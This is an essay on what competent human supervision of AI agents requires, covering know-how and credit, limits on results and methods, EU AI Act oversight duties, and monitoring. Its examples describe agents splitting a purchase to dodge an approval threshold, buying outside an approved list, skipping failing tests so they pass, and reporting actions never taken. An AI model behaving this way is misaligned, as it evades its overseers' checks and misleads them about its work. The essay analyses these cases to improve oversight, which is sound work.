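Outsourcing, however, requires that the expert know how to do what the person wants done. The person must also know how to get the expert's help and be able to evaluate the expert, for example by looking at a track record. Zhang contrasts Simon with Sam, whose disease is unknown to medicine. Sam is just as good at asking for help, but he doesn't know how to get better, because no doctor could cure him.

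These conditions don't exclude AI agents. Zhang allows people to outsource to instructions on a website, so the expertise doesn't have to belong to an individual. Lena would qualify if the agent reliably writes programs of this kind and she has good evidence that it does. Such evidence may be harder to find for agents than for doctors. Rousse and Scapini (2026), in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, describe the abilities of current AI systems as "jagged", meaning excellent at some things and erratic at others. An agent's success with last month's program is therefore weaker evidence about this month's than a surgeon's record is about the next operation.

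One objection is that Simon only knows how to get his stomach ache cured. Zhang replies that know-how concerns tasks, and that completing a task means bringing about some state of affairs. A marshal can know how to win a war, although winning a war isn't a single act. Simon's task is to bring it about that his stomach ache is cured, and he can complete it by getting a doctor to cure it.

This reply works only when the description of the task leaves the method open, as Zhang's own chess example shows. A beginner who can get a chess master to play Kasparov may know how to bring about Kasparov's defeat, but doesn't know how to beat Kasparov at chess. Similarly, Lena may know how to get the theatre a refund program without knowing how to write one.

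Even if Zhang is right about know-how, credit is a separate matter. During a history test, Chloe doesn't know what year Queen Elizabeth died, so she secretly texts a friend, who replies "1603". Zhang accepts that Chloe knew how to answer the question but says that she deserves little credit. People who outsource get partial credit for knowing whom to ask, and most of the credit can go to the expert. So relying on an expert lets people achieve a goal without earning them much credit for the success. Lena deserves some credit for choosing a good agent, but hardly any for the refunds being right.

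The manager has a different kind of know-how. Zhang remarks that a conductor's know-how isn't outsourced to the orchestra, because the players know how to play their parts but don't conduct the symphony. A conductor needs to hear when the oboe is wrong but doesn't need to be able to play it. Similarly, the manager decides what counts as a correct refund and checks whether the code the agent writes produces it.

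### The agent as part, partner or proxy

Philosophers have described other ways a person can act with or through something else. Each requires different things of the other party, and an AI agent meets some of these requirements better than others.

#### A part of the supervisor

Carter and Andrada think a person's skill can include a device. They describe three interior decorators who each choose excellent colours for a museum. Amy has normal vision and a trained eye. Charles is colour-blind, picks at random and gets lucky. Neil, who is based on the artist Neil Harbisson, is also colour-blind, but a device attached to his skull, the "Eyeborg", lets him perceive colours as sounds, and he has become a master at combining them. Intuitively, Neil chooses his colours as intentionally as Amy does. They conclude that a skill can depend partly on an external device if the person characteristically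 uses the device to exercise the skill, and if we would count the device as part of the person's thinking if it were inside the head.

On this model, the other party has to be a component rather than an agent. Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, distinguish AI devices that are non-autonomous parts of their user from autonomous systems such as delivery robots. Their example of a component is a navigation app that a taxi driver always has on and doesn't question when all seems well. A coding agent that plans and takes hundreds of steps by itself is more like the robot.

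The model also conflicts with supervision. As Zhang notes, philosophers usually count a device as part of someone's mind only if the person accepts its output automatically, and a supervisor is supposed to avoid doing that. If the manager trusted the agent as she trusts her own memory, she wouldn't compare its refunds with the old ones. A simple tool she uses to make the comparison would be a better candidate for an extension of her skill.

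#### A partner

Birch (2018), in *Joint know-how*, asks what each of two people must know for them to know how to do something together. His main example is a pair of brothers, John and Barney Biglin, rowing a boat. Neither needs to know how to row in the other's seat, which suggests that a manager may not need to know how to write code. But each brother must know how to predict and monitor what the other is doing and adjust to it in time to prevent failure. Each must also intentionally row in a way that makes this easy for the other, for example by keeping a steady rate.

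For Birch, joint know-how requires each partner to be able to adjust to the other. If Barney followed John's stroke but John couldn't respond to anything Barney told him, they would succeed only as long as nothing went wrong. Joint know-how can still go unused on a given day if everything runs so smoothly that neither partner has to adjust.

An AI agent can do much of what Birch asks of a partner. It can post its plan before it starts, point out a doubtful step and change course when the manager corrects it. Birch also requires the partner to intentionally make itself predictable, and philosophers disagree about whether AI systems have intentions. Even if they do, the manager's way of working may rule out joint know-how. If she sends her instructions and returns when the program is finished, she and the agent resemble two people who paint separate rooms of a house on separate days. Birch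 says such people can succeed through planning and individual know-how alone.

When the manager is in the loop, she and the agent are closer to a rowing pair, but her contribution could still be trivial. Birch imagines someone who defuses a bomb by cutting the wires that an expert on the phone tells him to cut. He succeeds, but shows only that he knows how to cut a wire. A supervisor who clicks whatever the agent recommends is in much the same position.

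Birch adds that partners usually acquire joint know-how by practising together, even if both are already good rowers. If supervision is similar, the manager's experience with one agent may not carry over fully to its replacement.

#### A proxy

Ludwig (2017), in *Proxy Agency*, explains how one person's action can count as another's. When a spokesperson reads out a statement, the organisation has announced something, provided that it has authorised her and that she and the audience accept her role. Ludwig also considers an investor who gives another person power of attorney over his investments. The investor counts as buying and selling shares, and he is intentionally handling his investments, but he doesn't intentionally make the particular trades. The treasurer's relation to the March refund is similar.

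Garcia-Godinez (2026), in *Proxy Responsibility*, holds that the principal (the person represented) and the proxy must both be agents capable of intentional action. The proxy must accept the role, with its rights and duties, and the proxy's action belongs to the principal only if it falls within the power the principal granted. An AI agent can stay within its instructions, but it is doubtful whether it can accept duties.

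Even if it could, proxy agency wouldn't establish credit. Ludwig's account covers only acts that depend on other people accepting an arrangement, such as announcing, selling and signing. As he says, you can't butter your bread by having someone else butter it. The refunds the program issues may be the theatre's, but that doesn't show who deserves credit for getting them right. Someone who knows nothing about investing can also grant power of attorney, so authorising an agent is no evidence of competence.

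### Judging work one could not do

A critic might say that the manager only appears competent, because nobody can recognise bad work unless they could have done it better. She can't read the code, so she wouldn't see that it rounds some amounts incorrectly or leaves customers' card details unprotected.

One reply is that checking is often easier than producing. Anyone can confirm that a key opens a door, but few people can cut a key. Similarly, the manager doesn't need to understand the program to see that it refunds £18 where her staff refunded £36.

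Rousse and Scapini give a real example of this from a consulting engagement that one of them led. Maya (not her real name), an accountant at a restaurant chain, had three months to build a live revenue-analysis system in Power BI, a data visualisation program. She had fifteen years of experience in restaurant accounting but had never used Power BI and couldn't program. At first she pasted in code from ChatGPT and nothing worked. Later she asked it to explain the steps, and compared everything it produced with her own Excel reports and the company's accounting system. She noticed, for example, when it returned figures for the whole fiscal year although she had asked for specific days.

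Maya couldn't have written the code, but she knew what the figures should be. This suggests that a supervisor doesn't need to be able to produce the work herself if she knows its subject and has something independent to compare it with. But this is a single success story, told by a consultant. Maya also had help. She joined a WhatsApp group of people with similar problems, and a financial controller in Mexico City showed her how he structured his data.

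Comparison with known answers has limits, too. The manager's 300 old refunds would expose the rounding error if some of them involved the affected amounts, but they wouldn't reveal anything about the card details. So she can have a good claim to credit for the program's correct refunds but none for its security. To supervise its security, she would have to learn something about the subject or bring in someone like Omar, who would then deserve much of the credit for that part.

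She might ask the agent to explain its code in plain language. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025), a study of business users, cites earlier research in which good explanations helped people with little programming skill understand and repair such code. But it also cites evidence that explanations make people rely more on AI recommendations even when the explanations are wrong. It adds that errors in AI-generated code are hard for experts as well as novices to detect, so being able to do the work doesn't guarantee being able to check it.

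### How experienced developers supervise

Most of the recent evidence concerns professional programmers. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) combined observations of 13 developers with a survey of 99. "Vibe coding" means letting an AI system write software without paying much attention to the code. The developers planned the work, supervised it actively and gave their agents only a few tasks at a time, though they did not always read the code. They also kept agents away from complex tasks and core business logic, but that finding is about 2025 agents and may already be out of date.

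The developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) began overseeing the agent while configuring it and planning the work, and continued through repeated verification. Their methods were mostly improvised and still changing. Programming skill alone would not have been enough for this, so the study supports treating supervision as a separate skill.

Programming skill doesn't make people confident in their oversight either. *Hedwig* (2026) includes a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents, 20 of whom had been programming for at least eight years. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs that pass review, and ten about security vulnerabilities. Eleven wanted the agent to check in with them at key milestones, and two more wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened.

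These studies don't show that supervisors need to know how to program, because they looked mainly at people who did. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* studied developers with at least three years of professional experience. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), which applies Sheridan's account of supervisory control to coding agents, set a similar minimum. A test of whether task skill is necessary would give the same agent and the same job to people with and without that skill, and count the faults each group caught. Maya's case makes it plausible that some people without the skill would do well when they know the subject and have reliable figures, and the card details show where they would probably do badly.

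### Whether reliance on AI erodes the competence

A competent supervisor may lose competence over time. In the *Hedwig* survey, 12 of the 21 respondents worried about losing their own understanding of the code they were responsible for. Telakivi and colleagues describe a hypothetical taxi driver who has become very good at getting around the city with an app but would have negligible navigation skills without it. They also mention a risk of "cognitive atrophy". None of this measures lost skill, since the survey recorded only what people feared and the driver is a thought experiment.

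Rousse and Scapini worry more about people who never acquire the skill. They cite research from 2025 suggesting that companies are hiring fewer juniors in jobs exposed to AI, while senior positions have stayed comparatively stable. Researchers still disagree about the cause. If the pattern continues, fewer people will get the early experience through which experts have traditionally learned to judge work. However, that evidence is about employment, and any loss of judgement would take years to become visible.

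Using AI can also build skill. In *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding, Applied to the Case of AI-Assisted Science*, Stuart distinguishes skills, which people learn and can control, from mere abilities such as ordinary eyesight. He argues that scientists can use an AI system's abilities to improve their own skills. Maya did something similar when she asked ChatGPT which steps to take instead of telling it to do the work. Rousse and Scapini recommend organising apprenticeships in a similar way, with protected jobs for beginners, regular review by people and shared collections of AI failures.

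The effect probably depends on which knowledge the supervisor stops using. If the theatre's staff never work out another refund by hand, the manager may lose the knowledge her checks depend on. But Omar could forget a lot about programming and the manager could still tell whether a school got the right amount.

### What European law expects of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act lists five abilities that human overseers of high-risk AI systems need. The Act classes systems as high-risk because of their potential effects on health, safety or fundamental rights. The table paraphrases the list from the European Commission's *Article 14* page and compares it with the three parts of supervisory know-how.

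| What overseers must be able to do | Part of supervisory know-how |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance | Noticing departures, with some help in setting limits |
| Stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output ("automation bias") | Noticing departures |
| Interpret its output correctly | Noticing departures |
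| Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Intervening |
| Intervene in its operation, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state | Intervening |

Nothing on the list corresponds directly to setting limits, probably because a high-risk system comes with an intended purpose and instructions for use, whereas a coding agent gets a new purpose with every request. A person could have all five abilities and still forget to tell the agent about school groups.

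The article also requires the provider to supply the system in such a way that overseers "are enabled" to do these things. A working stop button enables someone to stop the system, but doesn't ensure that they will know when to press it. The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out a complementary duty for deployers, the organisations that use such systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

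Article 26 doesn't specify how to establish that someone is competent. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance testing can't easily assess effective human oversight, which includes overseers staying aware of their tendency to over-rely on the system. An inspector can quickly test a stop button, but it is much harder to find out whether an overseer will still be sceptical after a thousand correct outputs.

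These duties have been postponed. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the standalone high-risk systems in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into the products covered by Annex I, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary of the amendments by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the same date for Annex III. The amending regulation (available on EUR-Lex) leaves Articles 14 and 26 unchanged.

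A program for theatre refunds probably wouldn't count as high-risk. Organisations that provide or use AI systems already have a more general duty to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. Article 14 aims to prevent harm rather than to allocate credit, so complying with it doesn't settle whether a success was due to the overseer.

### Questions for testing the competence

Someone judging a case could ask the supervisor these questions, ideally about a run whose result she hasn't seen yet, because almost any method looks sound once the run is known to have succeeded.

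1. What exactly is she claiming credit for? For correct refunds, she needs to know the refund rules. For secure software, she needs to know about security or to have involved someone who does.
2. Can she describe a result that would look right but be wrong? The manager might mention a school booking refunded at the ordinary rate. Lena could probably say only that the program might not work.
3. How would she discover the fault without taking the agent's word for it? Last year's refunds are a good answer. The agent's own explanation is a poor one, and so are tests that the agent wrote and nobody else examined.
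4. Does she find faults that someone has planted? This is better evidence than a description of her checks, since people can describe checks that they never carry out. The planted faults should be of several kinds, including some that her usual method might miss.
5. What does this particular agent tend to get wrong, and how does she know? Experience with an earlier version counts, but for less.
6. What would she do about a fault, and does she have the access and authority to do it? If only Omar can restore the old procedure and he is on holiday, she can notice a problem but not correct it.
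7. When did she last use the knowledge on which her checks depend? If the refund rules changed in the spring and she has not worked out a refund since, she may be comparing the program with answers that are no longer right.

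## Setting limits on results and methods before the agent starts

Suppose Ruth, the office manager at an architecture firm, needs laptops for 40 new staff. She gives an AI agent access to the firm's purchasing account and a short written brief. The agent must buy 40 laptops for at most £40,000 within 14 days. It must buy only from sellers on the firm's approved list, share no staff data, and ask her before placing any order above £10,000.

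The number, the price and the deadline make up Ruth's outcome corridor. The approved list, the rule about staff data and the duty to ask make up her means corridor. A limit belongs to the means corridor if one run could break it and another could keep it, even though both end with the same laptops at the same price on the same day.

Ruth can find the edges of her outcome corridor by identifying the worst result she would still accept. For the means corridor, she has to identify the methods she would refuse even if they produced an excellent result. This is probably harder, since she has to imagine ways of doing the job that she would never use herself.

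### What limits on results leave open

Suppose Ruth had set only the outcome corridor. The agent buys the laptops for £36,000 from a website that nobody at the firm has heard of, and they arrive within a week.

She got 40 laptops within budget on purpose, but she didn't choose the seller, and it is less clear whether she meant to leave that choice to the agent. Perhaps she didn't mind where the laptops came from, and leaving the choice open was part of her plan. Or perhaps she would have objected strongly to an unknown shop but never considered that the agent might use one, and leaving the choice open was a mistake. Her brief and the result would be the same either way.

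A means corridor helps separate these cases because it records what she would refuse. It also lets her claim more. With only an outcome corridor, the most she can say she did on purpose is get 40 laptops for under £40,000. With a means corridor that the agent follows, she can add that she got them from approved sellers and without passing on staff data. She still can't claim to have chosen the particular model or shop.

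Limits on methods aren't always worth setting. Hardly anyone minds how an agent renames holiday photos, for example. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) make a similar distinction for monitoring in *Intelligent AI Delegation*. Outcome-level monitoring checks only the final result, while process-level monitoring follows the steps and takes more resources. They consider process-level monitoring essential when a task is long or critical, or when the method matters as much as the result.

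### The normative agenda

Baum and colleagues argue that a supervisor who isn't going to watch the run needs to settle a "normative agenda" beforehand, an explicit and revisable statement of the conditions under which the agent acts for her. They think AI agents need this more than employees do. An employee of ten years has learned from training and conversation that the firm doesn't buy from strangers. An agent has no such history, and talking to it may not correct its tendencies, so the supervisor has to write down much of what a colleague would take for granted.

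An agenda typically has four kinds of content.

| Content | What it settles | What Ruth wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | What the agent should pursue, in how much detail, and what comes first if purposes conflict | 40 laptops, at most £40,000, within 14 days, with no order of priority |
| Authorisation boundaries | Which actions, tools, data and other parties are in or out of bounds | Approved sellers only, no sharing of staff data |
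| Considerations | Which values, commitments and institutional norms should guide the agent when the rules don't settle a case | Nothing |
| Escalation triggers | When the agent must hand a decision back | Any order above £10,000 |

The purposes correspond roughly to an outcome corridor, and the authorisation boundaries to a means corridor. The escalation triggers bring Ruth back in at points she chose in advance. She wrote no considerations, so the agent has the threshold for large orders but not the reason for it. Ruth knows the reason, which is that somebody should look at a large order before the firm commits the money.

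Considerations differ from rules because new facts can override them. In one of Baum and colleagues' examples, a researcher may decline unsolicited media requests, but not if the journalist turns out to be a long-standing collaborator. They argue that more detailed wording would not have anticipated every such exception. They therefore expect an agenda that contains only what the supervisor can state now and that she can revise later.

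Supervisors don't have to invent all of this themselves. The head of a research group inherits a confidentiality rule from her institution and a commitment to mentoring from her role supervising students. Ruth got her list of sellers from the finance department. This saves effort, but some of the competence behind a good corridor may then belong to whoever wrote the organisation's rules. Roles can also conflict, for example when a student urgently needs time on the day a funder expects a report. The supervisor then has to decide which comes first, or tell the agent to ask.

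An agenda merely expresses an intention, without providing oversight, unless something makes the agent respond to it. Baum and colleagues list three ways to do that: shaping the agent's dispositions, building constraints into its software, and putting barriers around it, such as limits on what it can access.

### Refusals that add up

In Baum and colleagues' example, the agent that handles the research-group head's messages declines several meetings in one week, each for a sensible reason, such as a taken slot or a peripheral topic. Most of the refusals go to students, because they tend to ask at short notice, when journalists and collaborators have already filled the diary. The head cares about mentoring and would reject this pattern, though she might not have objected to any single refusal.

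The same thing happens with an unpublished manuscript. The agent sends it to a colleague who asked for it and has a good reason to read it. After half a dozen such exchanges, confidential work is circulating more widely than the head would have allowed.

Approving each step might not have helped, since every step looked fine. She needed a limit on the total, such as an instruction that the agent ask her before turning away a third student in the same week. Limits for an agent that takes many small steps have to cover patterns as well as individual actions.

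The head neither intended to shut out her students nor knew that she had, but Baum and colleagues hold that she must still answer for it. If she then reads the log, sees the pattern, and leaves the agenda as it is, she has accepted the pattern, and it becomes harder to call the next week's refusals an accident.

Baum and colleagues build this kind of review into a three-phase cycle. In the specification phase, the supervisor writes the agenda and perhaps tries it out on simulated runs. The agent then acts. In the inspection phase, she compares what it did with the agenda and with anything she now realises she left out. (Specification corresponds to Sheridan's planning and teaching functions, and inspection to learning.) Inspection can reveal commitments she had never written down, such as the priority of students, and cases where the agenda didn't rank competing considerations. It also gives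 other people, such as the students, a chance to object.

Baum and colleagues call the cycle a spiral because each round is supposed to refine the agenda. That seems optimistic, since a busy supervisor might skip the inspection or keep adding exceptions to the agenda until nobody understands it. They accept that the work takes time and attention, and that written agendas and regular reviews can turn into "oversight theatre".

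The cycle also suits repeated work better than one-off jobs. The research-group head can correct next week's refusals, but Ruth is buying laptops only once, so she has to find the gaps in her brief before the agent spends the money. For example, she could have it describe every step it would take without carrying any of them out.

### Tracking

To judge whether an agent really responds to an agenda, Baum and colleagues use the idea of "tracking". It comes from the theory of meaningful human control, which grew out of the debate over autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, require an autonomous system to respond both to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts. Their test is whether the system would have behaved differently if those reasons or facts had been different. (The theory's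 other condition, "tracing", is that the outcome can always lead back to at least one responsible person.)

They adapted the test from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that people know something only if they wouldn't have believed it if it were false. In one of their examples, software learned to tell photos of wolves from photos of huskies. It classified new pictures without error, but it was only detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf photos, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

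An agent can stay inside a corridor in the same way. Suppose it buys from a seller on Ruth's list only because that seller is the cheapest. If she had crossed the seller off the list that morning, the agent would have bought there anyway. The purchase is within her limit, but the limit had no effect on it, so she can't take credit for the agent's choice of an approved seller.

According to *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (2022), tracking comes in degrees and depends more on how closely a system's behaviour varies with its controller's reasons than on how much the controller intervenes. This account fits a supervisor who sets limits and then leaves, and it is close to Bishop's view of control.

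But tracking alone doesn't show that the supervisor is in control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow the relevant reasons to belong to designers, programmers or legislators. If the agent avoids unknown shops only because its manufacturer blocks them, it may be under human control, but Ruth's list contributed nothing. She gets credit only if the agent tracks her reasons.

#### Immediate reasons and longer-term ones

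Baum and colleagues, following Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, distinguish proximal reasons, which bear on the next step, from distal reasons, which are plans, values and commitments that bear on the whole activity. A reason to brake now is proximal. A self-driving car might slow, merge and give way perfectly but still ignore the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Similarly, the agent that turned away students responded well to each clash in the diary but badly to the head's commitment to mentoring.

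Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, discusses a rule that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio proposed for such conflicts. The system should act on a proximal reason only if it doesn't conflict with a more distal one. In their example, Lucy wants to drive her self-driving car herself, and the car hands her the controls. When she fails to slow down for an obstruction, it takes them back, because safety is the more distal reason. In Ruth's case, a discount that ends tonight would be a proximal reason to order at once. Her wish to review large purchases before the agent makes them is more distal, so the agent should wait.

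Kozlovski also describes a proposal to give self-driving cars explicit moral boundaries. A car might be programmed to stay off lawns except in an emergency, but not to evaluate its passenger's choice of destination. This resembles a means corridor because it limits what the car may do and leaves the goal to the person.

Kozlovski's main objection is that reasons often fail to settle a choice. Someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist may find that neither is better and that they aren't exactly equal. Ruth's agent might face a smaller version of this choice between a lighter laptop and one with a longer warranty. Even if it tracked all her reasons perfectly, they wouldn't determine which one to pick. If it picks the lighter model, she gets laptops she accepts, but she hasn't chosen light ones on purpose. If she wants to make that decision herself, she should tell the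 agent to bring it to her.

### Four ways the order could go

The agent might carry out Ruth's brief in any of these ways.

| Run | Outcome corridor | Means corridor |
|---|---|---|
| **Approved order:** one order of £38,500 from an approved seller, which Ruth approves | Inside | Inside |
| **Unapproved seller:** one order of £36,000 from a shop that isn't on the list | Inside | Outside |
| **Overspend:** £43,000, by permitted methods | Outside | Inside |
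| **Split order:** four orders of £9,625 from an approved seller, without asking | Inside | Inside as written, outside as meant |

The approved order gives Ruth the best claim to credit. She aimed to get 40 laptops within budget from an approved seller, and she did. Her approval adds to her claim only if she read the order and would have rejected a bad one. If the list and the threshold also affected what the agent did, her limits help explain the success.

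#### The unapproved seller

Judged by results alone, the best run was the one that bought from the unapproved seller, because it saved £2,500 compared with the approved order. Suppose the agent asked Ruth to approve that purchase but showed her only the model and the price, and she agreed without knowing that the laptops came from a seller she would have rejected. She intentionally bought laptops for £36,000, but she didn't intentionally buy them from that seller.

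Like the treasurer with the supplier's correction, she could still gain some control over the result by checking the laptops and the seller before the return period ends. But she can't claim that her limits produced the saving, since the agent got it by breaking one of them. A more careful supervisor would also have asked who the seller was.

#### The overspend

Suppose the agent asked Ruth to approve an order of £39,200, and she did. The seller then added £3,800 for delivery and setup. Ruth bought 40 laptops from an approved seller on purpose, but she went over her budget without meaning to.

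If the request had shown £43,000 and she had approved it, the judgement would be different, because she would have raised her own limit and spent the £43,000 intentionally. A supervisor can change her limits during a run, as long as she does so knowingly and before the result is in.

#### The split order

The split order buys the same laptops at the same total price as the approved order, so someone who looked only at the result couldn't tell the two apart. The agent buys ten laptops at a time, so no order is above £10,000 and the agent never has to ask for approval.

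Whether this was a departure depends partly on why the agent split the order. If the firm has four offices and the agent sent ten laptops to each, the split has an innocent explanation. If the agent split the order to avoid waiting for Ruth, it treated her threshold as an obstacle. Ruth could test this by halving the threshold to £5,000 in a simulated run. If the agent then placed eight orders of £4,812.50, it would be responding to the number and ignoring the reason for it, as the photo software responded to snow.

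Ruth can still say that she intentionally got 40 laptops within budget from an approved seller. But the agent bypassed a check she had planned, which would have made a bad purchase less likely. So she had less control than in the approved order, and less of the success is due to her.

She can't declare afterwards that the split order was outside her corridor, because then she could disown any result she disliked. If she had added a consideration in advance, such as "I want to see large purchases before we commit to them", the split order would clearly have departed from it. Rewording the trigger as "ask before total spending passes £10,000" would also have blocked the split order, but unlike the consideration, it would still let the agent sign a three-year lease with a small first payment without asking her.

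Mateescu argues in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* that an agent can act consistently with the objectives someone gave it and still conflict with that person's intentions, so people need to be able to interrupt, revise and refuse what it does. Ruth, for example, would need to hear about the four orders while she can still cancel them.

### Too wide, too narrow or silent

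If Ruth had written only "get us some computers", almost anything the agent bought would have been acceptable. Even if the laptops turned out well, her brief would be no evidence that she had intended anything so specific. Mateescu argues that limits on spending, on types of decision and on when the agent needs fresh permission should keep its authority in proportion to what the user understands. Setting wide limits isn't a mistake if the supervisor doesn't care about the details, but then she can't take credit for them.

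Ruth could also specify too much. If she names the model, the shop, the price and the hour, she has made all the buying decisions herself and left the agent only to place the order. She would deserve credit for choosing well, but not for supervising. The plan would also fail if the shop sold out of that model. Tomašev and colleagues call the total effort of arranging and checking a delegated task the "delegation overhead", and note that for simple, predictable tasks it can outweigh the value of delegating.

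Requests for approval add to that burden. If the agent has to ask Ruth before every message to a seller, she may start approving them without reading. Tomašev and colleagues warn about this kind of alarm fatigue and suggest that systems let routine steps through and require more thought from people when the stakes or uncertainty are high.

A brief can also have sensible limits and still leave out something important. Ruth didn't mention keyboards, warranties or software in hers. The agent could have bought 40 refurbished laptops with Spanish keyboards and too little memory for the firm's drawing program without breaking any of her limits.

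The agent could help by asking about unclear instructions. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from research on organisations, where it means the range of instructions people carry out without question. They want agents to recognise when a permitted request is too ambiguous and check with someone. This would be useful, but it shifts part of the job of setting limits from the supervisor to the agent. If the agent asks Ruth which keyboard the staff need, she supplies the answer, but it was the agent that noticed her instructions left this out.

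### What users report

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) defines a delegation failure as a case in which an agent departs from the user's expectations, stated or not, about how to carry out a task. That is close to leaving the means corridor. Such a departure is a failure even if the result is good, and a bad result counts only if the agent's conduct caused it. The purchase from the unapproved seller would therefore be a failure, but the overspend might not be.

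The researchers collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They sorted 120 descriptions of failures by hand, then had a language model search larger samples for types they had missed, until it found no new ones. This gave them 23 categories in seven groups. A classifier built on a language model then found 6,623 reported failures in 4,367 of the posts. Compared with human judgements on a small sample, the classifier was usually right when it identified a failure, with an average precision of 95 percent, but it missed about a third of the failures.

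| Group | Share of reported failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resources | 29.0% | Runs on without making progress |
| Adherence | 26.8% | Ignores an explicit instruction |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Reports an action it never took |
| Autonomy boundaries | 15.7% | Takes a serious step without asking |
| Social norms | 6.8% | Sounds more certain than it should |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | Sends private data to the wrong party |
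| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | Passes a check without doing the job |

Buying from an unapproved seller would be an instruction violation, a category that makes up 13.0 percent of the reports, so writing a clear limit isn't always enough. An agent splitting the order to avoid asking looks like deceptive optimisation. In a similar case, a user asked an agent to get failing software tests to pass, and it marked them to be skipped.

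These shares don't show how often each failure happens. People tend to post about striking or annoying experiences, and most of the activity was in communities about coding or running models at home. The shares also didn't correlate with how many people in the researchers' follow-up study had experienced each failure.

The share of adherence failures fell from 31.4 to 20.7 percent over the period, while the share involving termination and resources rose. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models now follow instructions better and that users have responded by giving them larger tasks. If so, agents ignoring limits may become less of a problem than supervisors forgetting to write them.

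#### What people remember

For the follow-up study in July and August 2026, Mittal and colleagues recruited 73 experienced users of AI agents. They first asked each person to recall a time when an agent had failed to meet their expectations. Only 36 described a specific delegation failure, and the answers covered just 14 of the 23 categories. They then gave each participant written scenarios for five of the categories. This time, every category had happened to at least one participant. For example, 13 of the 16 people who read about excessive flattery or apology had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted.

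A supervisor who writes a brief from memory will probably leave out some problems she has already encountered. Going through a list of known failures should work better, though the study didn't test whether people write better limits that way.

The participants also expected more serious failures to be harder to notice. Average severity and average ease of noticing had a correlation of −0.61 across the 23 categories. This is a reason to rule out serious failures in advance instead of hoping to catch them. But the ratings were opinions, and some were about failures that the participants had only read about. Those who had experienced a failure tended to rate it as less serious and easier to notice.

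When participants described how they would work differently, they most often proposed changing the agent's instructions (36 percent of proposed changes). For failures involving autonomy, they tended to change the agent's permissions. One software user had started spelling out the boundaries of each task and reading every change before saving it, rather than relying on the agent's summary.

### Limits that someone can check or enforce

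A supervisor needs a way to check whether the agent kept to her limits. Tomašev and colleagues propose "contract-first decomposition", which means delegating a task only if someone can verify its result precisely. If the result is too subjective, complicated or expensive to verify, the delegator keeps dividing the task until someone can verify each part. They designed their framework mainly for large networks of agents and haven't tested it, but the principle also applies to a single supervisor.

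For example, nobody can easily verify that a laptop is "suitable". Ruth could divide the job by having the agent first list the models that meet the drawing program's published requirements, then collect quotes from approved sellers, and only then place an order. She could check the list and the quotes in a few minutes each. This doesn't work for every task. A logo's appeal is partly a matter of taste, and Tomašev and colleagues expect people to give repeated feedback on tasks like that. Dividing a task can also hide problems that appear only in the whole. Each refusal by the research-group head's agent, for instance, might have passed if checked separately.

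Some limits can hold even if the agent doesn't cooperate. Tomašev and colleagues recommend giving agents permission for specific operations, such as reading certain rows of a database, instead of broad access. For sensitive work, they would grant access only when the agent needs it and for as long as the task lasts. An agent that passes part of its work to another agent should hand over only the access that part requires. Ruth's agent needs to know how many laptops to buy, but it doesn't need the staff file, and it can't share what is in the file if she never provides it.

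They would also set stricter limits on steps that nobody can undo. An agent can draft an email freely, because someone can delete the draft, but sending it is final. Ruth's trigger depended only on price. It might have been better to make the agent ask before placing any order the firm couldn't cancel, and to set a lower price threshold for other orders.

The firm could have built several of these limits into its purchasing account. If the account had accepted only approved sellers, the agent couldn't have used the unknown shop. A cap of £40,000 on the final bill would have stopped the overspend, and a block on total spending above £10,000 without Ruth's approval would have stopped the split order. But none of these settings would have kept out the Spanish keyboards, because nobody had thought to specify a layout.

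## Noticing departures and intervening in time

When software can't enforce a limit, someone has to notice when the agent breaks it. Suppose Nadia runs customer service for an online furniture shop, where an AI agent answers emails, rebooks deliveries and issues refunds. It has to follow the returns policy, keep customers' addresses private and promise only delivery dates the warehouse has confirmed. The agent takes 200 actions a day, and four of them depart from these rules. Every action appears on Nadia's screen, and she can stop the agent or correct its work, so she is on the loop.

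### Monitoring as signal detection

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats monitoring as a signal detection task, like spotting an aircraft on a noisy radar screen. The overseer gathers cues, such as an unusually large refund, until the evidence justifies intervening. Suppose Nadia notices 75 percent of departures (her hit rate) and wrongly suspects 5 percent of acceptable actions (her false-alarm rate). Her day then looks like this.

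| | Nadia raises an alarm | Nadia lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| **4 departures** | 3 hits | 1 miss |
| **196 acceptable actions** | about 10 false alarms | about 186 correct passes |

She raises about 13 alarms, and fewer than a quarter of them identify actual departures. She correctly judges 95 percent of the acceptable actions, but there are 49 of those for every departure, so her 5 percent error rate produces more false alarms than correct ones.

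If she spends three minutes investigating each alarm, that takes about 38 minutes a day for one agent and about 6.4 hours for ten such agents. She also has to look at the actions themselves. At 15 seconds each, 200 actions take 50 minutes and 2,000 take more than eight hours. A person who supervises one agent well can't supervise ten in the same way, even if she judges each action as well as before.

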